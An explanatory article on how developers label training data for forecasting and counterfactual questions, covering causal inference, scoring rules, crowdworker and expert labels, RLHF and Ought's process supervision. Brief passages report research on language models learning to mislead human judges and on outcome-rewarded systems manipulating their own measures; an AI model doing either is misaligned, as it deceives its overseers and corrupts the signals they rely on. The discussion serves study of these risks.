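# Obtaining training labels for counterfactual and forecasting questions

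## What a training label is and why these questions lack one

In machine learning, a label is the answer or score that goes with a training question. Developers show a model the question, compare its output with the label, and adjust the model's parameters so that later outputs come closer to it. This works well where correct labels are plentiful. Questions about the future are harder to label because the answer does not exist yet. Questions about what an action would change are harder still, because nobody sees what happens both with and without the action.

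### Two ways to learn from labels

In supervised learning, the label is a correct answer for the model to imitate. The training set pairs each question with its correct answer, and an optimisation procedure changes the parameters until the model gives the correct answers a high probability. Developers hope that the skill then carries over to questions outside the set. Reinforcement learning does not require knowing the correct answer beforehand, only a way to score attempts. The model makes several attempts, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward that serves as its label, and the training algorithm makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

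Mathematics and programming suit both methods because answers are easy to check. If a math problem has a numerical answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the stored one in a fraction of a second. For code, a developer writes a set of tests once and then runs every attempt against them. The tests may miss a bug, so the labels are not perfect, but even the ten-thousandth label takes almost no extra work and is available while training is still under way.

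Before a vote, a city council might ask, "Would free bus travel in this city cut car traffic within a year?" This question has no stored answer, and there is no test to run.

### What the bus question asks

Let X be "the city abolishes bus fares on 1 January" and Y be "car traffic next December is at least 5% below today's level". Three different probabilities involving X and Y are easy to confuse.

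- P(Y) is the probability that traffic falls that far, whatever the council does. It takes in petrol prices, a possible recession, roadworks and the chance that fares go.
- P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given the news that fares have gone. The news is evidence about the city as well as about its buses. A council that abolishes fares may also be raising parking charges, in which case traffic might have fallen anyway.
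- P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone brings X about, in the city as it stands. The "do" marks the difference between learning that X is so and making it so.

The council needs the last of these probabilities both with and without the fare change, because "cut" means cut compared with the same year under the old fares. The effect is P(Y | do(X)) minus P(Y | do(not X)). A fall in traffic since last year doesn't establish that effect, since a recession could also cause one. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a forecasting benchmark set inside a strategy game, sorts its questions by the same three probabilities.

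The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranges causal questions on three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues that answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Sales records can show that people who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled the price, because earlier price rises happened under other conditions and customers may react differently to this one. More records of the same kind would not help. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for almost all causal systems, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level do not determine the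 answers to questions on higher levels.

Assumptions sometimes make it possible to calculate P(Y | do(X)) without an experiment. Suppose that only one factor Z, say the council's general hostility to cars, influences both the fare decision and the traffic. Then P(Y | do(X)) equals the sum, over the values z of Z, of P(Y | X, z) × P(z). That is, we find how often traffic fell in free-bus cities with car-hostile councils and how often it fell in those with other councils, then average the two figures, weighting each by how common that kind of council is among all cities. Using the result as a label means trusting that Z is the only common cause, and Pearl points out that in this simple case no pattern in the data could refute the assumptions.

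Bareinboim and colleagues also include a table that places supervised learning on the level of association and reinforcement learning on the level of intervention. However, a developer can't get answers to intervention questions just by switching to reinforcement learning. A robot that pushes blocks and is rewarded for where they land does learn about intervention, because its own pushes move the blocks. A language model rewarded for predicting traffic doesn't affect the traffic, so its reward carries only as much causal information as the traffic records used to calculate it. Supervised learning can also provide information about interventions if its training labels come from randomised trials, even if the training method is simple. For the bus question, the origin of the label matters more than the choice of algorithm.

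A counterfactual question is asked after the outcome is known. Suppose the council abolished fares, traffic fell by 7%, and a journalist asks whether it would have fallen by at least 5% had the fares stayed. In Pearl's notation this is P(Y_not-X | X, Y), the probability that Y would have held without X, given that X happened and Y held. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard calculation in three steps. Abduction uses the known facts to estimate the background conditions, such as a jump in petrol prices in March. Intervention puts the fares back. Prediction then works out the traffic under those same background conditions. The councillor in January had to average over every course petrol prices might take, while the journalist knows the course they took. Their questions can therefore have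 different correct answers, even though both concern the same city and the same fares.

Language models readily answer both kinds of question, including "what if" questions about unfamiliar interventions, which Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer. It is much harder to find out whether their answers are right. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), reports that advanced models do very well on one widely used counterfactual test, but its items typically give a single premise and ask what would have followed without it. They found few benchmarks for interventions (a term they use more loosely than Pearl does) or counterfactuals, and most of these draw on Wikipedia, news or common sense. Gendron and colleagues, who worked with news articles, name two obstacles to building better benchmarks. We can observe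 only one world, and real events have so many causes that annotators can hardly write down the truth by hand.

### One city, one outcome

Statisticians call the first of those obstacles the fundamental problem of causal inference. The name comes from *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which builds on a framework that Holland credits to Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). Any unit u, such as a patient, a plot of land or a city in a given year, has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u) if it gets the treatment and Y_c(u) if it gets the alternative, called the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Because each unit gets only one of the two, we can observe only one of its outcomes and therefore can't observe the difference.

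In Holland's example, a fourth-grade pupil spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then sits a test. Nobody will ever have that pupil's scores under both programmes for that year.

When the outcome is yes or no, we can list exactly what stays hidden. A city can be one of four kinds: traffic falls either way, falls only if the buses are free, falls only if fares stay, or falls in neither case. Suppose the council abolishes fares and traffic falls. That rules out the last two kinds, but it doesn't show whether traffic would also have fallen with fares in place, which is what the council wanted to know.

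Holland describes two ways around the problem, and both rest on assumptions that are usually untestable. One, which he calls the scientific solution, assumes that units stay the same over time or resemble one another. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure of having seen both outcomes, and is probably right, because lamps seldom come on by themselves at that moment. Before-and-after comparisons of traffic use the same reasoning with much less justification, because traffic changes from year to year for many reasons.

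The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit. The average effect equals the average outcome under treatment minus the average outcome under control, and the two averages can come from different units. Comparing forty cities that have free buses with forty that charge fares could yield an estimate, provided that how each city got its policy does not distort the comparison. Rubin concluded that researchers should randomise whenever they can, but that using carefully controlled data without randomisation is reasonable and in many cases necessary.

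Developers can therefore hope to obtain a training label such as "free buses cut traffic by 3% on average in cities like these", but they cannot obtain one for the effect in the specific city the question is about.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasts are usually probabilities, while events either happen or don't, so a grader needs a rule for scoring one against the other. The Brier score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better on both.

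Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 0.7 probability that traffic will fall and is deciding what probability to state. If she states q, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q². The table gives this expected score for four values of q, along with the expected logarithmic score and, for contrast, the expected value of a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome.

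| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected simple gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability does best under the Brier and logarithmic scores by stating 0.7. If the penalty is the simple gap between forecast and outcome, she does best by claiming certainty, and a model trained on that penalty would learn to exaggerate. Stating her true belief is the best choice under the Brier score for any belief p, because her expected penalty for stating q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Her choice of q doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

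Rules of this kind are "strictly proper". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. That paper treats higher scores as better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower scores as better. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat overconfidence. The Brier score on one question is at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite if an event that was forecast as impossible happens.

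A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to report her beliefs honestly, but those beliefs can still be wrong. One way to check them is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. About 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability should happen. Calibration is a property of a batch of forecasts, and a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. If traffic falls in a fifth of all cities, someone who says 20% for every city is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.16. Someone who can tell which cities are more likely to see a fall will get a lower, and therefore better, score.

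The formula requires an outcome. Next December's traffic count can serve as the outcome for P(Y). The difference between P(Y | do(X)) and P(Y | do(not X)) has no observable outcome, because the city will follow only one of the two policies.

### What is missing, and what waiting can cure

Lee and colleagues list three constraints on forecasting benchmarks drawn from the real world: outcomes resolve slowly, extreme events are rare, and counterfactual questions are hard to score. Vagueness is a fourth. These constraints often occur together but have different remedies.

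Late outcomes are the mildest case. The plain forecast about traffic in December can be resolved that month, meaning the question is settled once its outcome is known. But developers must wait a year to discover a mistake and learn from it, and questions about the 2040s take longer to resolve than most researchers can wait.

Waiting helps with rare events too, but only as fast as they occur. Suppose the question for each city is whether free travel will set off a strike that shuts the whole network for a month, and the true chance is 1%. A forecaster who says 2% is wrong by a factor of two, yet by the formula above her error adds only 0.0001 to her expected Brier score. Across a thousand cities, the expected number of strikes is about ten, while her forecast implies twenty. With thirty cities there will most likely be no strikes, and a forecast of 0% will then score best. If the event would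 be the first of its kind, there is no series of similar cases to wait for.

Vague questions stay unresolved however long anyone waits. "Cut car traffic" might refer to vehicles entering the centre, kilometres driven or time lost in queues, so two honest judges could look at the same December and disagree. Specifying the counters, the threshold and the date fixes this, but it can also change the question. "Will the city's road counters record 5% fewer cars next December?" can be resolved without argument, but the answer to forecast is P(Y), the probability of that drop whatever its cause, and the council wanted to know what effect the free buses would have.

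Neither waiting nor wording the question more carefully can produce a label for a branch that never happens. If the council abolishes fares, there will be a December count for the city with free buses but none for the same city with fares. Ending the scheme a year later would add a second count, but from a year with different petrol prices. If more cities try free buses, the estimate of the average effect will improve, but the effect in this city will remain unobserved. The journalist who asks her question afterwards has the same problem, because she already has all the data this city can supply for that year, and they don't include the label.

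## Answers written by people: crowdworkers, experts and forecasters

The most direct way to get a missing answer is to ask a person. A developer records people's answers to questions and trains a model to produce similar ones. These answers have come from crowdworkers who earn a few cents per item on online job sites, researchers who study interventions, and participants in forecasting tournaments. None of them has seen the counterfactual outcome, so their answers about it are guesses.

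### Crowdworkers and invented stories

*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) introduced TimeTravel, a dataset of 29,849 story endings rewritten by crowdworkers. Other crowdworkers had made up the original five-sentence stories, in which the first sentence sets the scene, the second adds a circumstance and the last three tell what follows. One worker replaced the second sentence with something contrary to it, so that at least one later sentence no longer fitted. A different worker then changed the ending as little as possible to make the story coherent again.

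In one story, Alec buys his daughter blocks because he thinks they will develop her scientific mind. The blocks have letters on them, and she makes words instead of structures. The first worker changed the story so that Alec couldn't afford new blocks. The second wrote an ending in which he makes lettered blocks at home and his daughter still makes words with them. It would also be sensible for her to borrow a neighbour's plain bricks and build a tower. Alec and his daughter are fictional, so there is no fact about what she would have done. The worker's ending records what a reader finds plausible, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge when they appeal to readers' shared background knowledge about how the world works.

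The method is cheap. One worker earned $0.24 for changing the sentence and a second earned $0.36 for writing the new ending, so the 16,752 training examples cost about $10,000 in wages. The second worker also checked the changed sentence and could send it back for another attempt.

Training on these endings had mixed results. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned small language models of the time (GPT and two sizes of GPT-2) and had crowdworkers rate 100 outputs from each on a three-point scale. On whether the ending respected the changed sentence, the larger GPT-2 scored 1.82 after training on the human endings and 2.05 without any training on the stories, while human endings scored 2.52. The trained model had learned to copy from the original story. For example, in a story about a football player who trips over an opponent, the changed sentence has him taking up the guitar, and the model wrote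 that he "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song".

Qin and colleagues conclude that more paired examples alone won't solve the task. However, the comparison is slightly biased against the labels, because the untrained model never saw the original ending and so couldn't copy it. Another version of the same GPT-2, which saw the original ending but learned without human rewritings, scored 1.66, so the labels seem to have helped somewhat once copying was possible. The ratings are also imprecise, since agreement between raters averaged 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

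Automatic grading reveals a more worrying problem with using such endings as answer keys. On a common measure of word overlap with the human endings, the trained GPT model scored 80, while endings written by people scored 65. Across 800 endings, overlap was higher for those that kept closer to the original plot and slightly lower for those that fit the changed sentence better. A model can therefore match the labels better than a person does while being worse at the task the labels are meant to represent. *DTO* (2026), a paper on a new training objective for story rewriting, still uses the dataset.

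### Crowdworkers and chains of influence

People have less room to invent answers about natural processes. For *WIQA*, Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers draw 2,107 influence graphs for 379 short paragraphs about processes such as beach erosion. An influence graph links changes with arrows marked plus or minus. For example, stronger wind makes bigger waves (plus), and bigger waves cause more erosion (plus). A program then turned paths through the graphs into 40,695 questions of the form "Does this change result in that one?", with the possible answers "correct", "opposite" and "no effect".

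Most of the labels come from multiplying signs. Plus times plus gives plus, so stronger wind leads to more erosion. If the wind drops, the first sign is minus, so the product is minus too. For "no effect" questions, the program took a change from an unrelated paragraph, such as more wildfires, and generated a question about its effect on the erosion. Occasionally that change did affect the outcome, which made the label wrong.

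Five workers independently answered each candidate question for the test set. Their agreement was 0.6 on the same alpha scale, and Tandon and colleagues kept the 88% of questions on which at least three of the five agreed. They did not filter the training questions, so perhaps an eighth of those have labels on which a panel would not have reached a majority. On the filtered test set, people scored 96% and the best model of 2019 scored 74%. The same model scored 62% when trained and tested without the paragraphs, which suggests that many answers follow from general associations between words such as "storm" and "erosion".

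Multiplying signs can't answer the bus question, because two paths give opposite results. Free fares put more people on buses, which means fewer cars, so the product of the signs is negative. But free fares also cost the city its ticket income, which may lead it to cut routes, and fewer routes mean more cars, so the product along this path is positive. The council wants to know which path is stronger, but the arrows in WIQA don't show the size of each effect.

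A third dataset avoids the problem by choosing questions that a rule can settle. IfQA, which Yu and colleagues published in 2023, has more than 3,800 questions that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia passages. One asks what the time difference between Los Angeles and Paris would be if Los Angeles were on the east coast of the United States. The answer, six hours, follows from time zones, so nobody has to guess how history would have gone. This makes the label reliable, but the question tests whether a model can look up facts and apply them under a false premise. The bus question can't be labeled this way because no similar rule settles it.

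High agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence about interventions. Five people who share a mistaken belief about buses will agree with each other. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues found only a few fine-tuning datasets for causal questions in text. All the training studies they list cover causal relations that the text states or implies, and none deals with interventions or counterfactuals.

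### How well experts predict what an intervention will do

Experts might guess better than crowdworkers, and researchers can test this with randomised experiments. They ask people to predict an experiment's results before seeing them, then compare the predictions with the measured average effects. This measures how accurate an expert's label would have been if the experiment had never been run.

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) reports one of the best-known tests of expert forecasts. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, and each group had a different reason to try hard. Some earned more per point, some raised money for charity, and some heard how well others had done. The researchers told 208 academic experts the results for three of the groups and asked them to forecast the results for the other fifteen.

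The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Seniority, citations and field of research did not predict an expert's accuracy. Experts as a group predicted the number of key presses more accurately than students and online workers did, but the non-experts ranked the treatments just as well. A developer who only needs to know which of two interventions works better might therefore gain nothing by paying for experts.

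The second test was much less encouraging. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists in small teams designed 54 four-week programmes to get members to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes raised weekly visits by a statistically significant amount, between 9% and 27%. The best one paid small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Several hundred outsiders, including professors of public health and practitioners of applied behavioural science, forecast the effects, but their forecasts did not identify the programmes that worked best.

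Several differences between the studies could explain this. The experts in the typing study knew three of the results, so they had a rough idea of how much effort to expect with and without pay. Some of the treatments were also easy to rank, since people tend to work harder for more money. The gym programmes were similar bundles of messages and small rewards, and their effects were probably close together.

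Noisy measurements may also explain part of the failure. Each programme had a little over a thousand members on average, so the measured effects varied partly by chance. If chance contributed as much variation as the real differences between programmes, even a perfect forecaster's predictions would correlate at only about 0.7 with the measured effects. Noise of that size would weaken the correlation for good forecasts, but it shouldn't eliminate it.

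An expert's label for an intervention question can thus be quite good or close to useless, and the expert's standing gives little indication of which. Familiar incentives and a few known results nearby seem to help. For free buses, trials in other cities could play that role, though the forecaster would still have to judge how far this city resembles them. (Language models have since taken similar tests, which belong with the discussion of randomised experiments.)

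### Forecasters' probabilities as training targets

Forecasting tournaments produce labels on a larger scale. Participants give probabilities for questions with clear resolution rules and revise them as news arrives, and the platform combines these probabilities into a daily crowd forecast. The forecasts are of P(Y), not of an intervention's effect, but they show what happens when a model trains on human judgement about the future.

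In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions from three tournaments into a dataset called Autocast. They preferred tournament questions because an earlier dataset had relied on crowdworkers without forecasting experience, and many of its questions were ambiguous or made no sense. Autocast comes with more than 200 gigabytes of news sorted by date. For each day a question was open, one of their models took the most relevant article of that day as input and updated its forecast.

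The target for that model was the average of the day's crowd forecast and the eventual outcome. If the crowd said 0.3 on a Tuesday and the event later happened, the target for Tuesday was (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65. The idea was that daily movements in the crowd's forecast show how sensible people respond to news, which the final outcome alone can't teach. About half of the questions had not resolved yet, and for those Zou and colleagues suggest the crowd forecast by itself as a stand-in for the truth. (Whether crowd forecast or outcome makes the better label comes up again with prediction markets.)

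Zou and colleagues judged that training on the crowd's daily forecasts neither helped nor harmed the models. On a combined score over all question types and model sizes, models trained with these forecasts averaged 37.8 and those trained without them averaged 37.2. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two groups of models also differed in architecture and in which articles they received. The best model got 65% of true-or-false questions right, compared with 92% for the crowd and 50% for guessing. The crowd's figure is high partly because it uses the last forecast before each question closed, when much of the relevant news was already out.

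In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to imitate both forecasts and the reasoning behind them. They had over six million forecasts from five platforms, but most human forecasts come with little or no explanation. So they had language models write the reasoning and used the human crowd's forecasts to choose which reasoning the model should imitate.

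For each training question, they picked up to five dates. For each date, they gave a model news from before it and had the model write out reasons and a probability, varying the prompts to get a range of attempts. They kept an attempt for training only if its Brier score was lower than the crowd's and its probability was within 0.15 of the crowd's. As the probability in the training target, they used the average of the model's forecast and the crowd's.

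Suppose the crowd says 0.60 and the event happens, which gives the crowd a Brier score of 0.16.

- An attempt at 0.55 scores about 0.20, which is worse than the crowd, and drops out.
- An attempt at 0.70 scores 0.09 and lies close enough to the crowd. It stays, with 0.65 as its target probability.
- An attempt at 0.90 scores 0.01, the best of all, but it lies 0.30 from the crowd and drops out as well.

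Halawi and colleagues added the last rule because bold forecasts look good whenever they happen to come true, so rewarding whatever turned out best would teach the model to be overconfident.

The models produced 73,632 pieces of reasoning, and 13,253 passed. For budget reasons, the team trained GPT-4 on only the 6,000 most recent of these. The final system combined three forecasts from this model with three from a newer GPT-4 that had not had this training. The table gives Brier scores on 914 test questions that opened after the models' knowledge cut-off.

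| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| System without fine-tuning or news | 0.206 |
| System with news, without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| System with fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.183 |
| System with fine-tuned GPT-4 | 0.182 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Crowd and full system, weighted 4 to 1 | 0.146 |

Fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.007, and access to news lowered it by 0.020. The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.003, but Halawi and colleagues warn that these are probably too small because forecasts made at different times aren't independent. The gain from fine-tuning is likely real but modest, and the system still does much worse than the crowd overall. It beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, on the roughly one-fifth of forecasts where the crowd was unsure, the question had opened recently and the system found at least five relevant articles.

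Halawi and colleagues' system got 71.5% of its questions right. That was better than Autocast's best model, and on harder questions, since the crowd got only 77% of them right. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on questions from the same dataset, with a plain prompt and no training on forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.178, level with Halawi and colleagues' full system. It may have partly remembered the answers, because the newest models of 2024 had knowledge cut-offs later than the dates when the questions resolved. For the same reason, the test set can no longer measure foresight in current models.

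Later progress came mostly from stronger general models and from rewards based on outcomes, and it didn't require collecting more human demonstrations. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 clearly outperformed earlier models in forecasting contests, and that reinforcement learning brought further gains.

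### Human reasoning and what it costs

ForecastBench publishes the written rationales of the human forecasters it surveys, along with their probabilities, and Karger and colleagues explicitly offer them for fine-tuning. The consent form includes a notice that participants' text may be used to train language models. The team did not fine-tune the models it tested, either on the rationales or on other data.

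The first round had 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Each person received 20 questions from a set of 200. Members of the public got $10 each for a one-hour survey, or 50 cents per question. Superforecasters each got a base payment of $1,000, or $50 per assigned question, for work spread over nine days, plus bonuses for accuracy. Many superforecasters answered extra questions. Together they gave about eight responses to each of the 200 questions, so their base pay comes to roughly $24 per response.

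The superforecasters cost more than the public but were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.096 for their median forecast against 0.121 for the public's. At these rates, a training set the size of TimeTravel's, with one superforecaster's answer per question, would cost between $400,000 and $840,000. Because expert time is so expensive, Karger and colleagues left questions about how likely two events are to happen together out of the human survey. Answers to those questions would be closer to what a council needs than a forecast of one event alone.

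Zou and colleagues point out that people can't practise on past events the way a model can, because they know how things turned out. The same problem affects written demonstrations, since someone who explains in 2026 how likely a 2024 election result was will find it hard to keep the result out of the explanation. Human reasoning that isn't influenced by the outcome has to be collected before the question resolves, so the supply can't grow faster than new questions and the people willing to answer them.

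### Can a model outdo the people it imitates?

Imitation limits how accurate a model can become, because the loss in supervised learning is lowest when the model gives each answer with the same probability as the demonstrators. If 80% of transport experts answer "yes" to the bus question, the model with the lowest loss says "yes" with probability 0.8, whether or not free buses work. If the experts share a mistake, correcting it would raise the model's loss.

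A model trained on people's answers often performs worse than the people who wrote them. An expert may rely on a report that never enters the training data, so the model learns the conclusion without the evidence and can't tell when the conclusion would change. The GPT-2 models that failed on the guitar example had learned to make small edits without learning the reason for them.

One reply is that a model can learn from many people at once and average out their errors. Say that each forecaster's error on a question has a part b that all of them share and an individual part with variance s². The expected squared error of the average of n forecasters is then

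b² + s²/n.

With b = 0.05 and s = 0.15, the expected squared error is 0.025 for a single forecaster and 0.0034 for the average of 25. Adding more forecasters can't reduce it below 0.0025, the square of the shared error b.

This reply is correct but incomplete. The typing study found this pattern. A model that minimises squared error against many people's probabilities will learn their average and can be more accurate than nearly all of those people. A language model that imitates their written answers also reproduces the variation among them, but a developer can sample several answers and average those, as Halawi and colleagues did with six forecasts. Accuracy is then limited to that of the crowd average. In the gym study, averaging a few hundred forecasts did not produce a useful ranking, because averaging can't supply knowledge that none of the forecasters has.

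Another reply is to imitate only the best demonstrations. This can in principle produce a model that beats the crowd, but the improvement comes from the information used to pick those demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues used the outcome of each question. A single outcome is weak evidence of skill, so checking one piece of reasoning against it lets through many lucky forecasts along with the skilled ones. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the crowd says exactly that. Someone who says 0.7 is less accurate, yet will have the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is six times out of ten. It would take nearly 400 independent questions of this kind before the crowd's expected advantage reached twice its standard error.

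Their results are consistent with this. The fine-tuned model was slightly more accurate than the language models that produced its demonstrations, but not more accurate than the crowd, even though every selected attempt had beaten the crowd on its own question. It's unclear how much of the gain came from selection, because the training targets were averaged with the crowd's forecast. The model was therefore partly imitating the crowd, and the published comparisons don't separate the two effects.

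Selecting people by their record over many questions is more dependable than selecting single answers. The superforecasters in ForecastBench earned their status this way, and DellaVigna and Pope found that signs of effort and ability helped somewhat to identify the better forecasters among non-experts. If enough questions resolve, this selection can make human labels for plain forecasts more accurate than those most forecasters would write.

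A question about the effect of free buses in one city never gets a confirmed answer, so a developer could only pick people who have done well on other questions, such as those about the average results of past experiments, and assume that their skill carries over to this one.

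## Human judgements of answer quality

Someone who can't write a good answer may still recognise one, so a developer can have the model write several answers and ask people which is best. People can do this for any question, including one that never resolves. The labels don't depend on outcomes, but they record only what a judge thought of an answer.

### From comparisons to rewards

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see a question with two answers and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a question and an answer as input and gives the answer a score r. A formula from the statisticians Bradley and Terry turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

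P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that people prefer either one is 0.5. An answer that scores one point higher than the other is preferred with probability 0.73, and a two-point lead raises this to 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The original model then writes new answers, and the reward model's scores for them serve as rewards.

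Judgements of answer quality are fairly cheap. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid $1.50 to $3 for a three-minute judgement of an answer about a long text, while a superforecaster's response in ForecastBench cost roughly $24. Once trained, a reward model can score more answers without further human work. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how much approval the reward model predicts. Training a language model against the reward model raises the predicted approval, and the developer hopes that correctness rises with it.

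Relying on human judgements is most reasonable when judging an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. Similarly, a reader who has the original article can often tell which of two summaries misses the main point, even if she couldn't write a good summary herself.

Suppose a model gives the council two estimates of how much free buses would cut traffic. The first is 8%, and it cites two cities that abolished fares. The second is 1%, because most of the new passengers would otherwise have walked or cycled. A judge can check that both cities did abolish fares, and that each answer compares free buses with paid buses in the same year. These checks remove many bad answers, and a model trained on them might well reason better about buses. But if both answers pass, the judge must decide which estimate is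 closer to the truth, which is no easier than answering the council's question. The gym study showed that even professionals can fail to rank interventions.

Judges also pick an answer when they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. The paper suggests that people may have no real preference between two routine factual replies or two greetings. Someone who has never thought about bus fares may choose arbitrarily between answers of 8% and 1% to a question about them. Asking the same person twice would expose unstable choices, but it would not catch a judge who is consistently wrong.

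### Judging the steps instead of the answer

Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, explained in a talk why open-ended questions are hard to delegate to experts. The person asking can't check the result, because it may be ten years away and hard to interpret even then. She also can't check all of the expert's reasoning, because she lacks the knowledge she asked the expert for.

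In 2022, Ought proposed training models on the steps that lead to an answer, which it calls supervising process. Supervising outcomes means rewarding a system for its final results, however it reached them. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems much as engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope, which they expected to work before they had seen it do so because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

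The method starts by splitting a long-range question into short tasks that each make sense on their own. People then demonstrate these tasks or judge a model's attempts at them, and developers use the demonstrations and judgements as labels to train a model for each task. A model can learn to split up questions in the same way. Ought's example is the question of whether to take iron supplements. The tasks include clarifying the question, searching for papers, checking whether each study was a randomised trial on similar people, discarding the weak studies and summarising the rest.

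Ought expected the approach to help especially with long-range forecasting and policy decisions, because their outcomes aren't available for training. It also argued that the approach was safer, because a system rewarded for outcomes has an incentive to manipulate whatever measures them. Ought feared that highly capable systems would do this in catastrophic ways.

The bus question could be split up like this.

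| Step | Can a judge check it before the vote? |
|---|---|
| Define "car traffic", the threshold and the comparison | Yes |
| Find cities that abolished fares | Mostly, though a missing city is hard to notice |
| Discard studies in which other policies changed too | Yes, with some training in statistics |
| Read off how many bus trips were added and how many replaced car trips | Yes, against the studies |
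| Decide how far those figures apply to this city | Only by forming an opinion |
| Predict whether the council will cut routes to make up for lost fares | No, this is another forecast |
| Combine everything into a probability | The arithmetic yes, the weights no |

Suppose the city has 100,000 car trips and 40,000 bus trips a day, and the studies suggest that free fares add 30% to bus trips, or 12,000 a day. If a fifth of those replace a car trip, car traffic falls by 2.4%, and if half do, it falls by 6%. The council's threshold of 5% lies between these figures, so the answer depends on which share applies. A judge can confirm that both calculations are correct without learning which share is right.

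The proposal assumes that a long question can be reduced to short tasks that people can judge separately. Ought calls this reduction the fundamental problem to solve. The proposal also assumes that good steps produce a good answer, which can fail if nobody thought to include a necessary step. For example, if free buses become so crowded that existing passengers go back to their cars, every step in the table could earn full marks and the forecast would still be wrong. Small errors also accumulate. If each of the seven steps is independently right 95% of the time, all seven are right only about 70% of the time.

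Stuhlmüller's talk described early tests of a related method. Participants read a long article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One participant tried to give a judge an honest answer about whether the plan could have worked, and another tried to trick the judge into accepting a false one. The judge hadn't read the article and had to choose between the answers by asking smaller and smaller questions, down to what a particular passage said. At the time of the talk, Stuhlmüller had a design and hoped for fairly conclusive evidence within a year. The article could settle any dispute in his tests, but no such article exists for the bus question.

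Ought later built Elicit, an AI research assistant. Reviewing literature covers the second, third and fourth steps in the table, which are the ones a judge can check well. Ought also worried that training on outcomes would become the dominant approach, as it had in computer vision and language processing. A commenter on its essay agreed that anyone running the kind of system Ought proposed would be under strong pressure to train all of it on the final result. Training on outcomes has since been very successful in mathematics and programming. A version of Ought's idea continues in AI safety research as MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"). An overseer scores each step by how sensible it looks in advance, and the step's actual consequences never affect its reward. This discards useful information on most tasks, but the effect of free buses in one city has no observable outcome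 to train on anyway.

### Forecasters scored on their reasoning

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested whether rewarding good reasoning leads to accurate forecasts. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning or both. All participants first took a 90-minute course, which taught habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Over ten months, they could then make forecasts on up to 137 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

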